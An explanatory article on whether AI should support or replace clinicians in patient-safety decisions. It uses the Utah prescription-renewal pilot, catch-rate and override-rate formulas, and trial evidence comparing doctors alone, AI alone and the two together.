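# Whether AI should support or replace expert judgement in patient-safety decisions, and how to keep professionals in the loop

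## Safety decisions in health care and the ways AI can take part in them

Patient safety is the part of health care that deals with harm from care itself, such as a wrong dose or an operation that nobody needed. Hospitals and clinics now use artificial intelligence (AI) in many of the decisions that can lead to such harm, for example to read scans, check prescriptions, suggest diagnoses and sort incident reports. For each use, someone has to decide whether the AI advises a professional, acts under a professional's supervision or acts alone. The professional is often a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, but sometimes an incident investigator or a drug-safety assessor.

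*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a case in which either accepting or overriding an AI tool's advice could harm the patient. An endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones and glands, examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule that looks like a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, in which a needle takes cells from the nodule, and perhaps to further unnecessary treatment. A doctor who overrides the flag has to document the reasons for skipping the biopsy and reassure the patient. If the AI was right, overriding it delays the patient's treatment, and the doctor may be liable.

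Neither the doctor nor the AI is plainly the better judge. Ultrasound is central to assessing thyroid nodules, but its accuracy varies a great deal with the operator's experience and technique, according to *The human variable* (2026), a commentary on a trial of doctors working with AI. The judgement that a nodule "looks like a cyst" is therefore stronger evidence from some doctors than from others. The American Association of Clinical Endocrinology (AACE, 2026) reported that the AI tools cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are not yet widely used, so for now relatively few endocrinologists will see an AI flag on a nodule.

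### At the bedside and away from it

The thyroid decision is a bedside decision, meaning that it concerns one patient and must be made soon. Diagnosis, prescribing and triage (deciding who needs care first) are also bedside decisions. The AI tools used in them are regulated to very different degrees. Toro-Tobon contrasts the risk scores in emergency departments, which are often local, unregulated products, with diagnostic AI in radiology, which regulators treat as medical device software. Generative AI, which writes text on request, has also reached primary care, often as an unregulated general-purpose product.

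Patient-safety work aims to prevent harm caused by care itself, and much of it happens away from the patient. In incident analysis, investigators read reports of accidents and near misses and try to work out why they happened. In medication review, a pharmacist or doctor checks everything a patient takes, sometimes at the bedside, for doses that no longer suit the patient or drugs that interact badly. Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of drug side effects, for which the World Health Organization set up an international programme in 1968 after the thalidomide tragedy. Assessors collect reports of suspected side effects, remove duplicates and code each report in standard terms. They then look for a signal, meaning a hint that a drug may be causing a harm nobody had linked to it.

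The harm from mistakes in pharmacovigilance varies widely. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), gives two examples. If software misses some duplicate reports in a very large database, patients suffer little or no harm. If it detects a very serious signal late, while huge numbers of people are taking the drug, the consequences for public health could be dramatic, though this happens very rarely. The endocrinologist has the patient and the scan at hand and may notice a mistake, but nobody is similarly placed to notice a missed signal.

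### From preparation to replacement

In decision support, AI informs a decision that a professional makes. In replacement, the AI's output takes effect without a professional judging the individual case. CIOMS describes a continuum between the two, from AI that only does "preparatory work" for a human assessor to a nearly automatic system on which a person performs quality checks.

One limited role for AI is to gather information for the people who decide. Cancer specialists meet in tumour boards to agree on each patient's treatment, using a file prepared beforehand. *Beyond autonomy* describes a Microsoft system, designed with several university hospitals, in which AI agents for radiology, pathology and clinical records assemble this file in minutes instead of hours. The specialists still decide, but they may not see what the software left out.

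One step further on, the AI offers an opinion about the case itself, as the thyroid tool does, and the professional weighs it.

At the next level of involvement, the AI drafts the decision and a professional must approve it before anything happens. A programme in Utah began this way, and its planned phases cover most of the remaining range. Since January 2026, the state has waived some of its rules so that Doctronic, an AI chatbot, can renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines for $4 per renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). In phase one, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). In phase two, the physician reviews the prescription soon after it is issued. In phase three, a physician reviews only a random sample, according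 to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*

Phase one is decision support and phase three is replacement, though the software could be identical in both. Phase two is hard to classify because a physician judges every case, but may do so after the patient has received the tablets.

Sources differ slightly on how much checking comes before the last phase. According to Nonalgorithmic, the first 250 requests in each group of medicines are reviewed beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) mentions only the first 250 patients, which would mean much less checking if there are many groups. The programme has moved slowly. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order, though the company expected to switch to fully automated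 refills soon.

The chatbot also transfers patients to a doctor at the company's telehealth service if their requests need more attention. This is a form of deferral, a rule by which the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a professional. Deferral saves more work when the AI handles more of the cases itself. Between January and September the service received 2,317 requests, and according to Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter.

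In the most automated arrangement, no professional reviews individual cases. CIOMS suggests that removing personal data from side-effect reports, and coding the drugs and events in them, may suit automation with minimal human intervention. It does not extend this suggestion to judging whether a drug caused an event, because that often depends on clinical context and other explanations that the data do not capture.

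CIOMS takes three further terms for human oversight from the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines. With a *human in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a *human on the loop*, a person helps design the system and monitors its operation, but does not handle each decision. A *human in command* oversees the system's overall activity, including its legal, social and ethical effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it. Utah's reviewing physicians are in the loop in phase one and on the loop in phase three. The state officials, who can change or cancel the pilot, are in command throughout. CIOMS warns that other sources distinguish these roles differently.

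### When support works as replacement

The definition of a human in the loop requires only that a person *can* intervene, not that they do or have the time to.

A common worry is that human review of AI output becomes cursory approval, and Abulibdeh (2026) argues in *Who's really in the loop?* that this often happens. As a hypothetical example, suppose a pharmacist has to approve 400 prescriptions that an AI has already checked, in an eight-hour shift with no other duties. That leaves 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the pharmacist can properly check only 96, and the other 304 rely on the AI's check even though the pharmacist has signed them. The system is nominally decision support, but it replaces the pharmacist's judgement for about three-quarters of the prescriptions without anyone having decided that it should.

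Labelling a tool "autonomous" or "decision support" therefore settles little. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a paper on what medicine can learn from aviation, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) argue that very few algorithms in medicine work truly independently and that the two categories lie on a continuum. They also distinguish the level of automation from the clinician's agency, meaning the room a clinician has to exercise judgement. A highly automated tool can leave a doctor with a great deal of agency or hardly any, and a rigid protocol can take agency away without any AI.

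Official categories show the same blur. The American Medical Association maintains the codes with which US doctors report their services to insurers, and AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts AI software for this purpose. "Assistive" software brings out relevant data without drawing a conclusion. "Augmentative" software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score. "Autonomous" software interprets the data by itself, at one of three levels:

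- At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician has to accept or reject the recommendation.
- At Level II the physician gets a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens, for instance through an alert.
- At Level III the software starts the action itself and carries on unless a physician steps in. A pump that adjusts a patient's insulin on its own would fit this description.

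Utah's phase one looks like Level I, which makes it "autonomous" in the AMA's terms but decision support by the definition above. Both usages are valid, because the AMA classifies what the software produces, while the distinction between support and replacement depends on who judges the case. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, doctors had asked for clearer guidance on when they must interpret an output and when it can stand by itself. The question comes up more often than it did, as the code set held one AI code in 2021 and the panel has now accepted 43.

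### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

How much a flag should count depends on three numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. *Prevalence* is how common the disease is among the patients the tool is used on.

In an invented example, a clinic uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity to assess 1,000 thyroid nodules, of which 100 are cancers (a prevalence of 10%).

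| | AI flags it | AI does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The tool finds 90 of the 100 cancers, but it flags 270 nodules in total, so only a third of the flagged nodules are cancers. This share is the *positive predictive value*, or precision, and it is the figure that matters to a doctor looking at a flag.

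In a clinic where only 1% of nodules are cancers, 1,000 nodules would include 10 cancers, and the same tool would flag 9 of them along with 198 of the 990 benign nodules. Because cancer is rarer there, the positive predictive value drops from 33% to about 4%, or 23 flags for every cancer found.

The endocrinologist's disagreement with the AI is probably closer to the 1% clinic. Cancer should be rare among nodules that a competent doctor has already judged to be cysts, so a flagged nodule in this group is less likely to be cancer than a flagged nodule that nobody has looked at. This assumes that the tool is as accurate on that group as on nodules in general, which it may not be. It also assumes that the doctor is good at recognising cysts, and doctors vary in this skill.

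Designers can usually trade sensitivity against specificity by changing how suspicious a case must look before the tool flags it. CIOMS advises setting this balance by comparing the consequences of missed cases and false alarms, which depend on what happens after a case is flagged. In its example, software searches for duplicate reports of side effects. If a person will review each suspected pair, the software can flag weaker matches. If the software deletes suspected duplicates by itself, it should require a stronger match, since a wrong deletion removes a real report. A tool tuned for decision support may therefore be badly tuned for replacing the person who decides.

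### Who should decide, and what keeps the professional able to

All these arrangements raise the same two questions: who should decide, and what keeps the professional able to?

Published views conflict on who should make safety decisions. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) states that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review, concludes that people and AI together do better than either alone, but it excluded studies that looked only at fully automated AI.

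Two rates help to show how both could be true in different places. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewing professional corrects. The *wrongful override rate* is the share of its right outputs that the professional changes to wrong ones. In the table above the AI is wrong about 190 nodules and right about 810. A reviewer with a catch rate of 50% and a wrongful override rate of 10% corrects 95 errors and adds 81, which leaves 176, slightly fewer than before. Give the same reviewer a tool that is wrong only 50 times in 1,000, and the review corrects 25 errors and adds 95. The total rises from 50 to 120. (This counts a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as equally bad, which they are not.)

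The other question is about the professional, since neither rate stays fixed. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching and judging for oneself. An endocrinologist who orders the biopsy because the tool recommended it, without looking at the nodule again, shows this bias. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less because it usually works. The two overlap, but a complacent reviewer may have stopped looking at the outputs altogether.

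Other changes take longer, such as *deskilling*, in which a professional loses a skill by relying on AI. *Never-skilling* happens when a trainee doesn't learn a skill because AI did the work from the start, which leaves no earlier skill to regain through practice. Both can go unnoticed while the AI is running, because results on the ward may be as good as before. Detecting them requires measuring *unaided performance*, which is how well the professional does the task without the AI.

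## Measuring whether the professional, the AI or the two together decide best

To choose who should make a decision, a hospital needs to know how often the professional errs alone, how often the AI errs alone, and how often they err when working together, all on the same kind of case. Most studies measure only two of these. A trial that gives half its doctors an AI tool shows whether the tool helps them, but not whether doctors using the tool do better than the tool alone. A study that compares an AI with unaided doctors shows which does better alone, but not how well they do together, which is how most hospitals would use the AI.

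Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two possible gains. *Augmentation* means the pair does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A hospital adding AI to an existing service may need only augmentation. A hospital deciding whether to keep a reviewer has to test for synergy, because if the AI does better without the reviewer, the reviewer is adding errors. It has to do this before deciding, since the same doctor can improve one tool's results and worsen another's.

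### When review reduces errors

Let e be the share of its outputs that the AI gets wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate and w the reviewer's wrongful override rate. The AI errors that the reviewer fails to correct make up e(1 − c) of all cases. The right outputs that the reviewer turns into wrong ones add (1 − e)w. The error rate after review is therefore:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Without review it is e. Review helps if the sum is smaller than e, which is the case when (1 − e)w is less than ec, or:

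c/w > (1 − e)/e

The fraction on the right is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, the reviewer has 19 correct outputs they could wrongly overturn for each error they could fix.

If a reviewer catches half of this AI's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs, the ratio c/w is 50, well above 19, and the error rate falls from 5% to 3.45%. If a less careful reviewer catches 30% of the errors and wrongly changes 4% of the correct outputs, the ratio is 7.5 and the error rate rises to 7.3%. The second reviewer may still feel useful, because the 15 errors they correct in every 1,000 cases are easier to notice than the 38 they introduce.

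| AI's error rate | c/w must exceed | Highest w a reviewer can afford if c is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |

Reviewers therefore have to get better as the tool improves if they are to stay useful. If an AI errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches half the errors does net harm by changing more than about one in 200 correct outputs to wrong ones. The share of errors that reviewers catch may well also fall, if the errors that a better tool still makes are ones that people find hard too.

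The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad. To weight errors by harm, let h be the harm of a wrongful override divided by the harm of an AI error that gets through. The condition becomes c/w > h(1 − e)/e. Suppose an AI error means a missed drug interaction that puts someone in hospital, a wrongful override means a safe drug arrives a day late, and the first is ten times as bad. Then h is 0.1, and the required ratio at a 5% error rate drops from 19 to 1.9, so the less careful colleague is now worth having.

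A single weight is often too coarse, because both the AI and the reviewer can err in either direction. In the invented thyroid clinic, review cut the total from 190 errors to 176. Split by type, the result looks worse. The reviewer, who catches half of the tool's errors and spoils a tenth of its right outputs, finds 5 of the 10 missed cancers but dismisses 9 of the 90 that the tool had found, so missed cancers rise from 10 to 14. Needless biopsies fall from 180 to 162. If one missed cancer is as bad as 20 needless biopsies, the weighted harm goes up from 380 to 442, even though there are fewer errors. Review does harm here as soon as a missed cancer counts for more than four and a half biopsies. (If the same doctor could only add biopsies and not cancel them, the weighted harm would be 352, which is better than either.)

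### Experiments that measured all three

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which is called augmentation. It did worse than whichever was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so there was no synergy on average.

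The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Both results appeared in a single experiment, in which an AI that was right 73% of the time helped people to spot fake hotel reviews and to classify birds. People working alone were right 55% of the time on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI, they were right 69% and 90% of the time. The AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, and so was the break-even ratio of about 2.7, so the difference must lie in how well people picked out the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, but they did not test this.

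The AI in these experiments predates mid-2023. Many of the participants were students or online workers, not clinicians, and results varied greatly between experiments. The split is the finding most likely to hold, because the formula explains it. It also weakens the case for human review, as AI has become better at more tasks since then.

In the best-known medical example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

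The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, this trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. It does not prove that AI fails to help doctors, though people often cite it as proof. The review also notes that nobody tested why the doctors failed to match the model. One possible reason is that the researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, while 16 of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had used the tool less than once a month or never. Some of the gap may therefore reflect skill at prompting rather than a habit of rejecting good answers. A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, followed up on this result by testing AI as a first or a second opinion.

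*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports real decisions on which the formula can be tried. In the study, 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. The system ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model well behind the best of 2026. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse with the AI than without it.

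This is a clear success by the usual with-and-without test, but the study's counts show that the AI alone was right in 87.5% of the same 736 decisions, about five points more than the doctors who had its help. The doctors ended up right in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, a catch rate (c) of 34%. They ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, a wrongful override rate (w) of 10%. The ratio c/w is 3.2, but with an AI error rate of 12.5% it would have to be 7 for the doctors to match the AI.

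The doctors made more errors by refusing good advice from the AI than by giving up right answers when it was wrong. In 61 of the 67 wrongful overrides, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and kept it. In the other 6, the doctor abandoned a right answer that the AI shared. Before seeing the AI's advice, the doctors had correctly answered 48 of the 92 cases it got wrong, but they gave up 17 of those answers. Even if they had kept all 48, they would have caught only 52% of the AI's failures, too few to break even with a wrongful override rate of 10%.

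A stronger model would have raised the break-even ratio. The same system scored 93.0% when it ran on GPT-5 and answered the larger set of questions from which the study took its sample, which would put the ratio at about 13.

### Newer models against doctors

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 series, a generation after GPT-4. On the six diagnostic cases from Goh's trial, o1-preview scored a median of 97%. It had a wider lead on five cases about treatment and next steps, which came from a companion trial of 92 doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. The medians on those five cases were 34% for doctors alone, 41% for doctors with GPT-4, 42% for GPT-4 alone and 89% for o1-preview. Doctors with GPT-4 had roughly matched GPT-4 alone, but o1-preview alone scored more than 40 points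 higher than they did. No one had measured how well doctors would do with o1-preview.

The part of the study that drew most attention compared o1 with two senior doctors on 76 real patients who had come to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each case, o1 and each doctor listed likely diagnoses from the text of the health record. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing which came from the AI.

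| Moment | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages are the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. At triage, o1 was correct for 51 patients, and the two doctors for 42 and 38. By admission, o1's lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients.

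Two doctors are a small sample, and Fortune (2026) reported that both were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. The main job at triage is also to decide who needs care first and where each patient should go, not to name the diagnosis. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur warned that a model can get the diagnosis right and still suggest needless tests that could harm the patient. These limits don't make the doctors look better than o1 at the task they shared, but they do restrict what the result can justify. Brodeur and colleagues call for trials in real care.

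The best comparison so far for 2026 models is *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026), which tested doctors and AI systems in 150 simulated primary care consultations in Polish. The cases were synthetic, but the doctor or AI had to ask questions to get the facts, which is closer to practice than reading a finished summary. Eight doctors, three of them still in training, ranked the right diagnosis first in 57.0% of cases. The figure was 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70.7% for GPT-5.6-sol, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, 78.7% for Kimi K3 and 82.0% for Doctorina, a product that the lead author's company makes.

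Reviewers rated 26.3% of the doctors' treatment plans poor or very poor, compared with 5.3% of those from Claude Opus 5. The doctors did better on a looser test that also accepted a diagnosis from the reference list of alternatives, scoring 85.0%, ahead of GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini.

The company's stake in Doctorina is a reason for caution about that system's first place, but less so about the other four models' results, which the company had no motive to inflate. A more serious limit is that no doctor worked with any of the AIs. With Claude Opus 5 wrong in 26% of cases, a reviewer would need a c/w ratio of only 2.8 to help, which a competent doctor might reach. But a competent doctor might also fall short, because in eight cases all five AI systems got the main diagnosis wrong, and in seven of those so did every doctor who saw the case. Eight cases are few, but they are consistent with the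 worry that people will struggle to catch what the best systems miss.

### AI in working clinics

In studies of live care, the roles are reversed. The professional decides and the AI reviews the decision, so e becomes the professional's error rate, and c and w describe what happens after the AI's advice.

The largest of these studies took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. About half of the officers had AI Consult, a tool running on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal required them to read the advice before continuing, but they could still reject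 it.

Doctors then rated a random sample of the notes. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

These figures imply that, without AI, the raters found an error in about 35% of diagnoses and 57% of treatment plans. When errors are this common, almost any review helps. For treatment, the break-even ratio is below one, so the AI could have spoiled a slightly larger share of the right plans than it repaired of the wrong ones and still have reduced errors overall. A hospital whose doctors err in 5% of cases would need a tool much better at telling right decisions from wrong ones.

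Training also mattered. In the first month, before managers coached staff and told them how often they had left red warnings unresolved, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. The ratings are also unreliable, because two doctors rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could also be chance.

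*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the same tool at Penda, which measured patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the estimate favoured the AI, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's notes and treatment plans.

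The notes improved, but any gain for patients was too small for the trial to detect. One explanation is that most primary care patients recover regardless of what the officer writes down, which leaves little room for improvement within two weeks. Another is that officers often did not act on the advice. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the officers followed only 20% in full and 57% in part.

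A third possibility, for which there is direct evidence from Nigeria, is that better notes do not mean better decisions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received advice from a language model and wrote a revised plan. A doctor then examined the same patient, provided the actual care, and later judged both plans without knowing which was which.

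The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The doctors who had been in the room found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's help lowered this by about one percentage point, which could be chance. Academic doctors who had only the written records of 59 selected patients found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. For those same patients, the doctors who had been in the room found a drop of under 4 points, which could also be chance.

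The academic doctors had more training, so they may have been right, particularly about high blood pressure, which accounted for most of the disagreement. But laboratory tests also gave little support for the AI's advice. Of the 27 additional anaemia tests it led to, one was positive. This casts some doubt on the Penda error rates, which are also based on doctors reading notes.

Abaluck and colleagues also provide what amounts to a catch rate. They sorted each piece of advice by whether it would move the plan closer to the examining doctor's or further away. The health workers rejected about 66% of the advice that would have moved the plan further away and 63% of the advice that would have moved it closer. They were therefore rejecting advice more or less at random, and their presence in the loop protected patients mainly by reducing the effect of all the AI's advice, good or bad.

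None of these clinic studies let the AI decide alone, so they can show whether AI helps a professional, but not whether the two together decide better than the AI alone. The evidence on that comparison still comes from written cases.

### What written cases leave out

By the time a case is written up as a vignette, a clinician has already taken the history, examined the patient and left out what seemed irrelevant. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their cases therefore did not test interviewing, gathering data or knowledge of the place where the patient is being treated. Brodeur and colleagues add that their study covered only text, while doctors also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is.

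These gaps add noise and also affect c, because a doctor at the bedside often catches an AI's error by knowing something that the AI does not. A vignette that gives both of them the same text removes that advantage and may make review look less useful than it is. The Nigerian study did nearly the reverse, giving the AI the examining doctor's observations in place of the health worker's. The AI's suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but it still gave more than one piece of advice per patient that would have taken the plan further from the doctor's.

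Vignettes also overstate how well reviewers perform in practice, because participants know that someone is grading them, see one case at a time and face no queue. A pharmacist near the end of a shift may catch far fewer errors.

The choice of cases also distorts e. Goh and colleagues left out simple cases, which is sensible in a test of reasoning, but a hospital's ordinary work includes many of them. An AI with a 20% error rate on hard vignettes might have a 3% error rate on the ward, which would raise the break-even ratio from 4 to 32. A reviewer could therefore meet the break-even ratio on the vignettes but, with the same skill, fall short of it on the ward.

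### Running the comparison on a hospital's own cases

A hospital can compare the professional alone, the AI alone and the two together without putting a patient at risk. It could start with Penda's *shadow mode*, in which the AI runs on live cases and the software stores its output without showing it to staff. After a few weeks the hospital has the professional's decision and the AI's for the same patients, which covers the first two arms.

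The third arm needs people who see the AI's output. In the designs that Chanda and Abaluck used, the professional records a decision, sees the AI's advice, then records a final decision. This gives c and w directly and shows whether a wrong final answer came from following the AI or from ignoring it. However, committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice. If staff will see the AI's answer first in daily use, the test should include a group that works in that order.

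Someone then has to judge which decisions were right, which is usually the hardest part. If a later result, such as a biopsy, will show this, the hospital can wait for it. But nobody biopsies a nodule that both the doctor and the AI thought harmless, so the hospital will miss errors they share unless it follows up those patients. Where there is no later result, the Nigerian study suggests using a judge who has examined the patient, at least for a sample of cases. The judge should not know which plan had AI help, and should see the plans in random order, because the doctors in Kano tended to be harsher on the one they read first. Having a second judge assess some of the same cases shows how far to trust the first.

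This measurement needs more cases than most people would guess. Suppose a hospital reviews 1,000 cases with an AI that errs in 5% of them, which leaves 50 errors to catch. If the reviewer catches 25, the true catch rate (c) could plausibly lie anywhere between 37% and 63%. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 10 of the 950 correct outputs, the wrongful override rate (w) could be between 0.6% and 1.9%. At the least favourable ends of both ranges, c/w is about 19.5, just above the 19 required. A thousand cases are therefore barely enough to show that a good reviewer helps, and too few to judge a middling one. With an AI that errs in 1% of cases, the same number of cases would contain about 10 errors, too few to estimate c with any useful precision.

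A hospital can learn more from the same effort by using shadow mode to find cases where the AI and the professional disagreed, and giving reviewers more of those cases. It then has to reweight the results to match the normal mix of cases. Even so, reviewers who see an error in every fifth case may stay more alert than they would on the ward, so the share of errors they catch in such a test is probably an upper limit on what they would catch in practice.

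The AI's answers can also vary between runs. Nkansah and colleagues ran Doctorina twice on the same 150 cases, and the main diagnosis was right both times or wrong both times in only 85% of them. Running each case once can therefore give misleading results, particularly when two tools perform similarly.

The hospital should also break the results down by type of reviewer. In a 2026 study of stroke care, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions among non-specialists from 60% to 85%, but made no significant difference to expert specialists. The experts had less to gain from the AI, but they may also be the only reviewers who know enough to improve on its decisions. An average over all staff could hide the fact that one group's review improves the AI's decisions while another's makes them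 worse.

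## Choosing between support and replacement for a given decision

Error rates alone can't settle whether AI should support or replace expert judgement. A hospital may know that an AI errs less often than its doctors, but not who would be accountable for a mistake or how patients would get care when the software fails. For many decisions, nobody has measured the error rates, so people rely on general arguments whose premises hold for only some decisions.

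### The case for decision support

The case for leaving the decision with a professional starts with context that a model can miss. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, describe two patients, one getting worse and one recovering, whose measurements match at one moment. A model that reads only that moment makes the same prediction for both, though one is ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. A nurse who has watched both since the morning would not confuse them. Some of AI's best-known successes are in self-contained tasks that don't require this kind of context, such as finding diabetic eye disease in photographs. Sokol and colleagues doubt that such tasks are typical of medicine.

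Professionals, like software, often decide without the patient's full context. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record adds to a pharmacy's dispensing history, such as kidney tests, a recent pregnancy or a discharge note that stops a drug the pharmacy still lists as active. It also points out that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most US states can give an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. The office concedes that this does not fully defend its chatbot pilot. A pharmacist has the patient at the counter, an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and in long-term illness the changes since the last visit matter most. Context is therefore a strong reason to involve a professional if they can see a deciding fact that the software can't, but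 a weak one if both read the same record. A hospital can check which applies by listing the facts that would change the decision and finding out who has them when it is made.

A professional's knowledge of context protects patients only if the professional uses it to notice the AI's errors, and this is the weakest premise in the case for support. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* reports that W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, believes most clinicians lack the time or expertise to do this. Price cites an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that had learned features of the hospital where it was built and failed at other hospitals. A doctor who sees one plausible reading at a time is unlikely to notice such a fault. The catch rates measured so far also support Price's view. The doctors in Chanda's dermatology study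 corrected a third of the AI's errors, and the health workers in Kano rejected good advice about as often as bad.

One reply is that these reviewers had too broad a job. Price would give clinicians a clear, limited role for as long as they stay in the loop. A doctor with one minute cannot re-judge a whole case, but could confirm that the patient is not pregnant and is still taking the drug. We would need to measure how often such checks catch errors.

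Someone must also be responsible for the decision. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for any harm it causes. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI would be responsible in the same way, mostly because nobody has yet asked the courts. But a person or company can be responsible for a decision without having judged the case, as a hospital is for its nurses' decisions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in the state's pilots carries a licensed physician's name, even if the physician only set the protocol that the AI followed.

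This kind of responsibility has to be arranged deliberately, however. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's memorandum proposed removing the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Responsibility therefore needs to be settled before launch, but the need for someone to be accountable is a poor reason to have a doctor look at every case.

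The fourth premise is that care must continue when the AI fails, since one fault can stop the software everywhere at once. For some decisions, a short delay does little harm or patients can get what they need another way. If the renewal service went down, a Utah pharmacist could already give a patient up to 30 days' supply of most regular medicines without asking the prescriber. Volume is a harder problem, because a critical failure in the state's newer pilots sends every case back to physicians. At five minutes a request, a service with 1,000 requests a day would then need about 83 hours of doctors' time daily, and few companies would keep ten doctors on standby for that. The premise therefore matters most for decisions that are both urgent and numerous.

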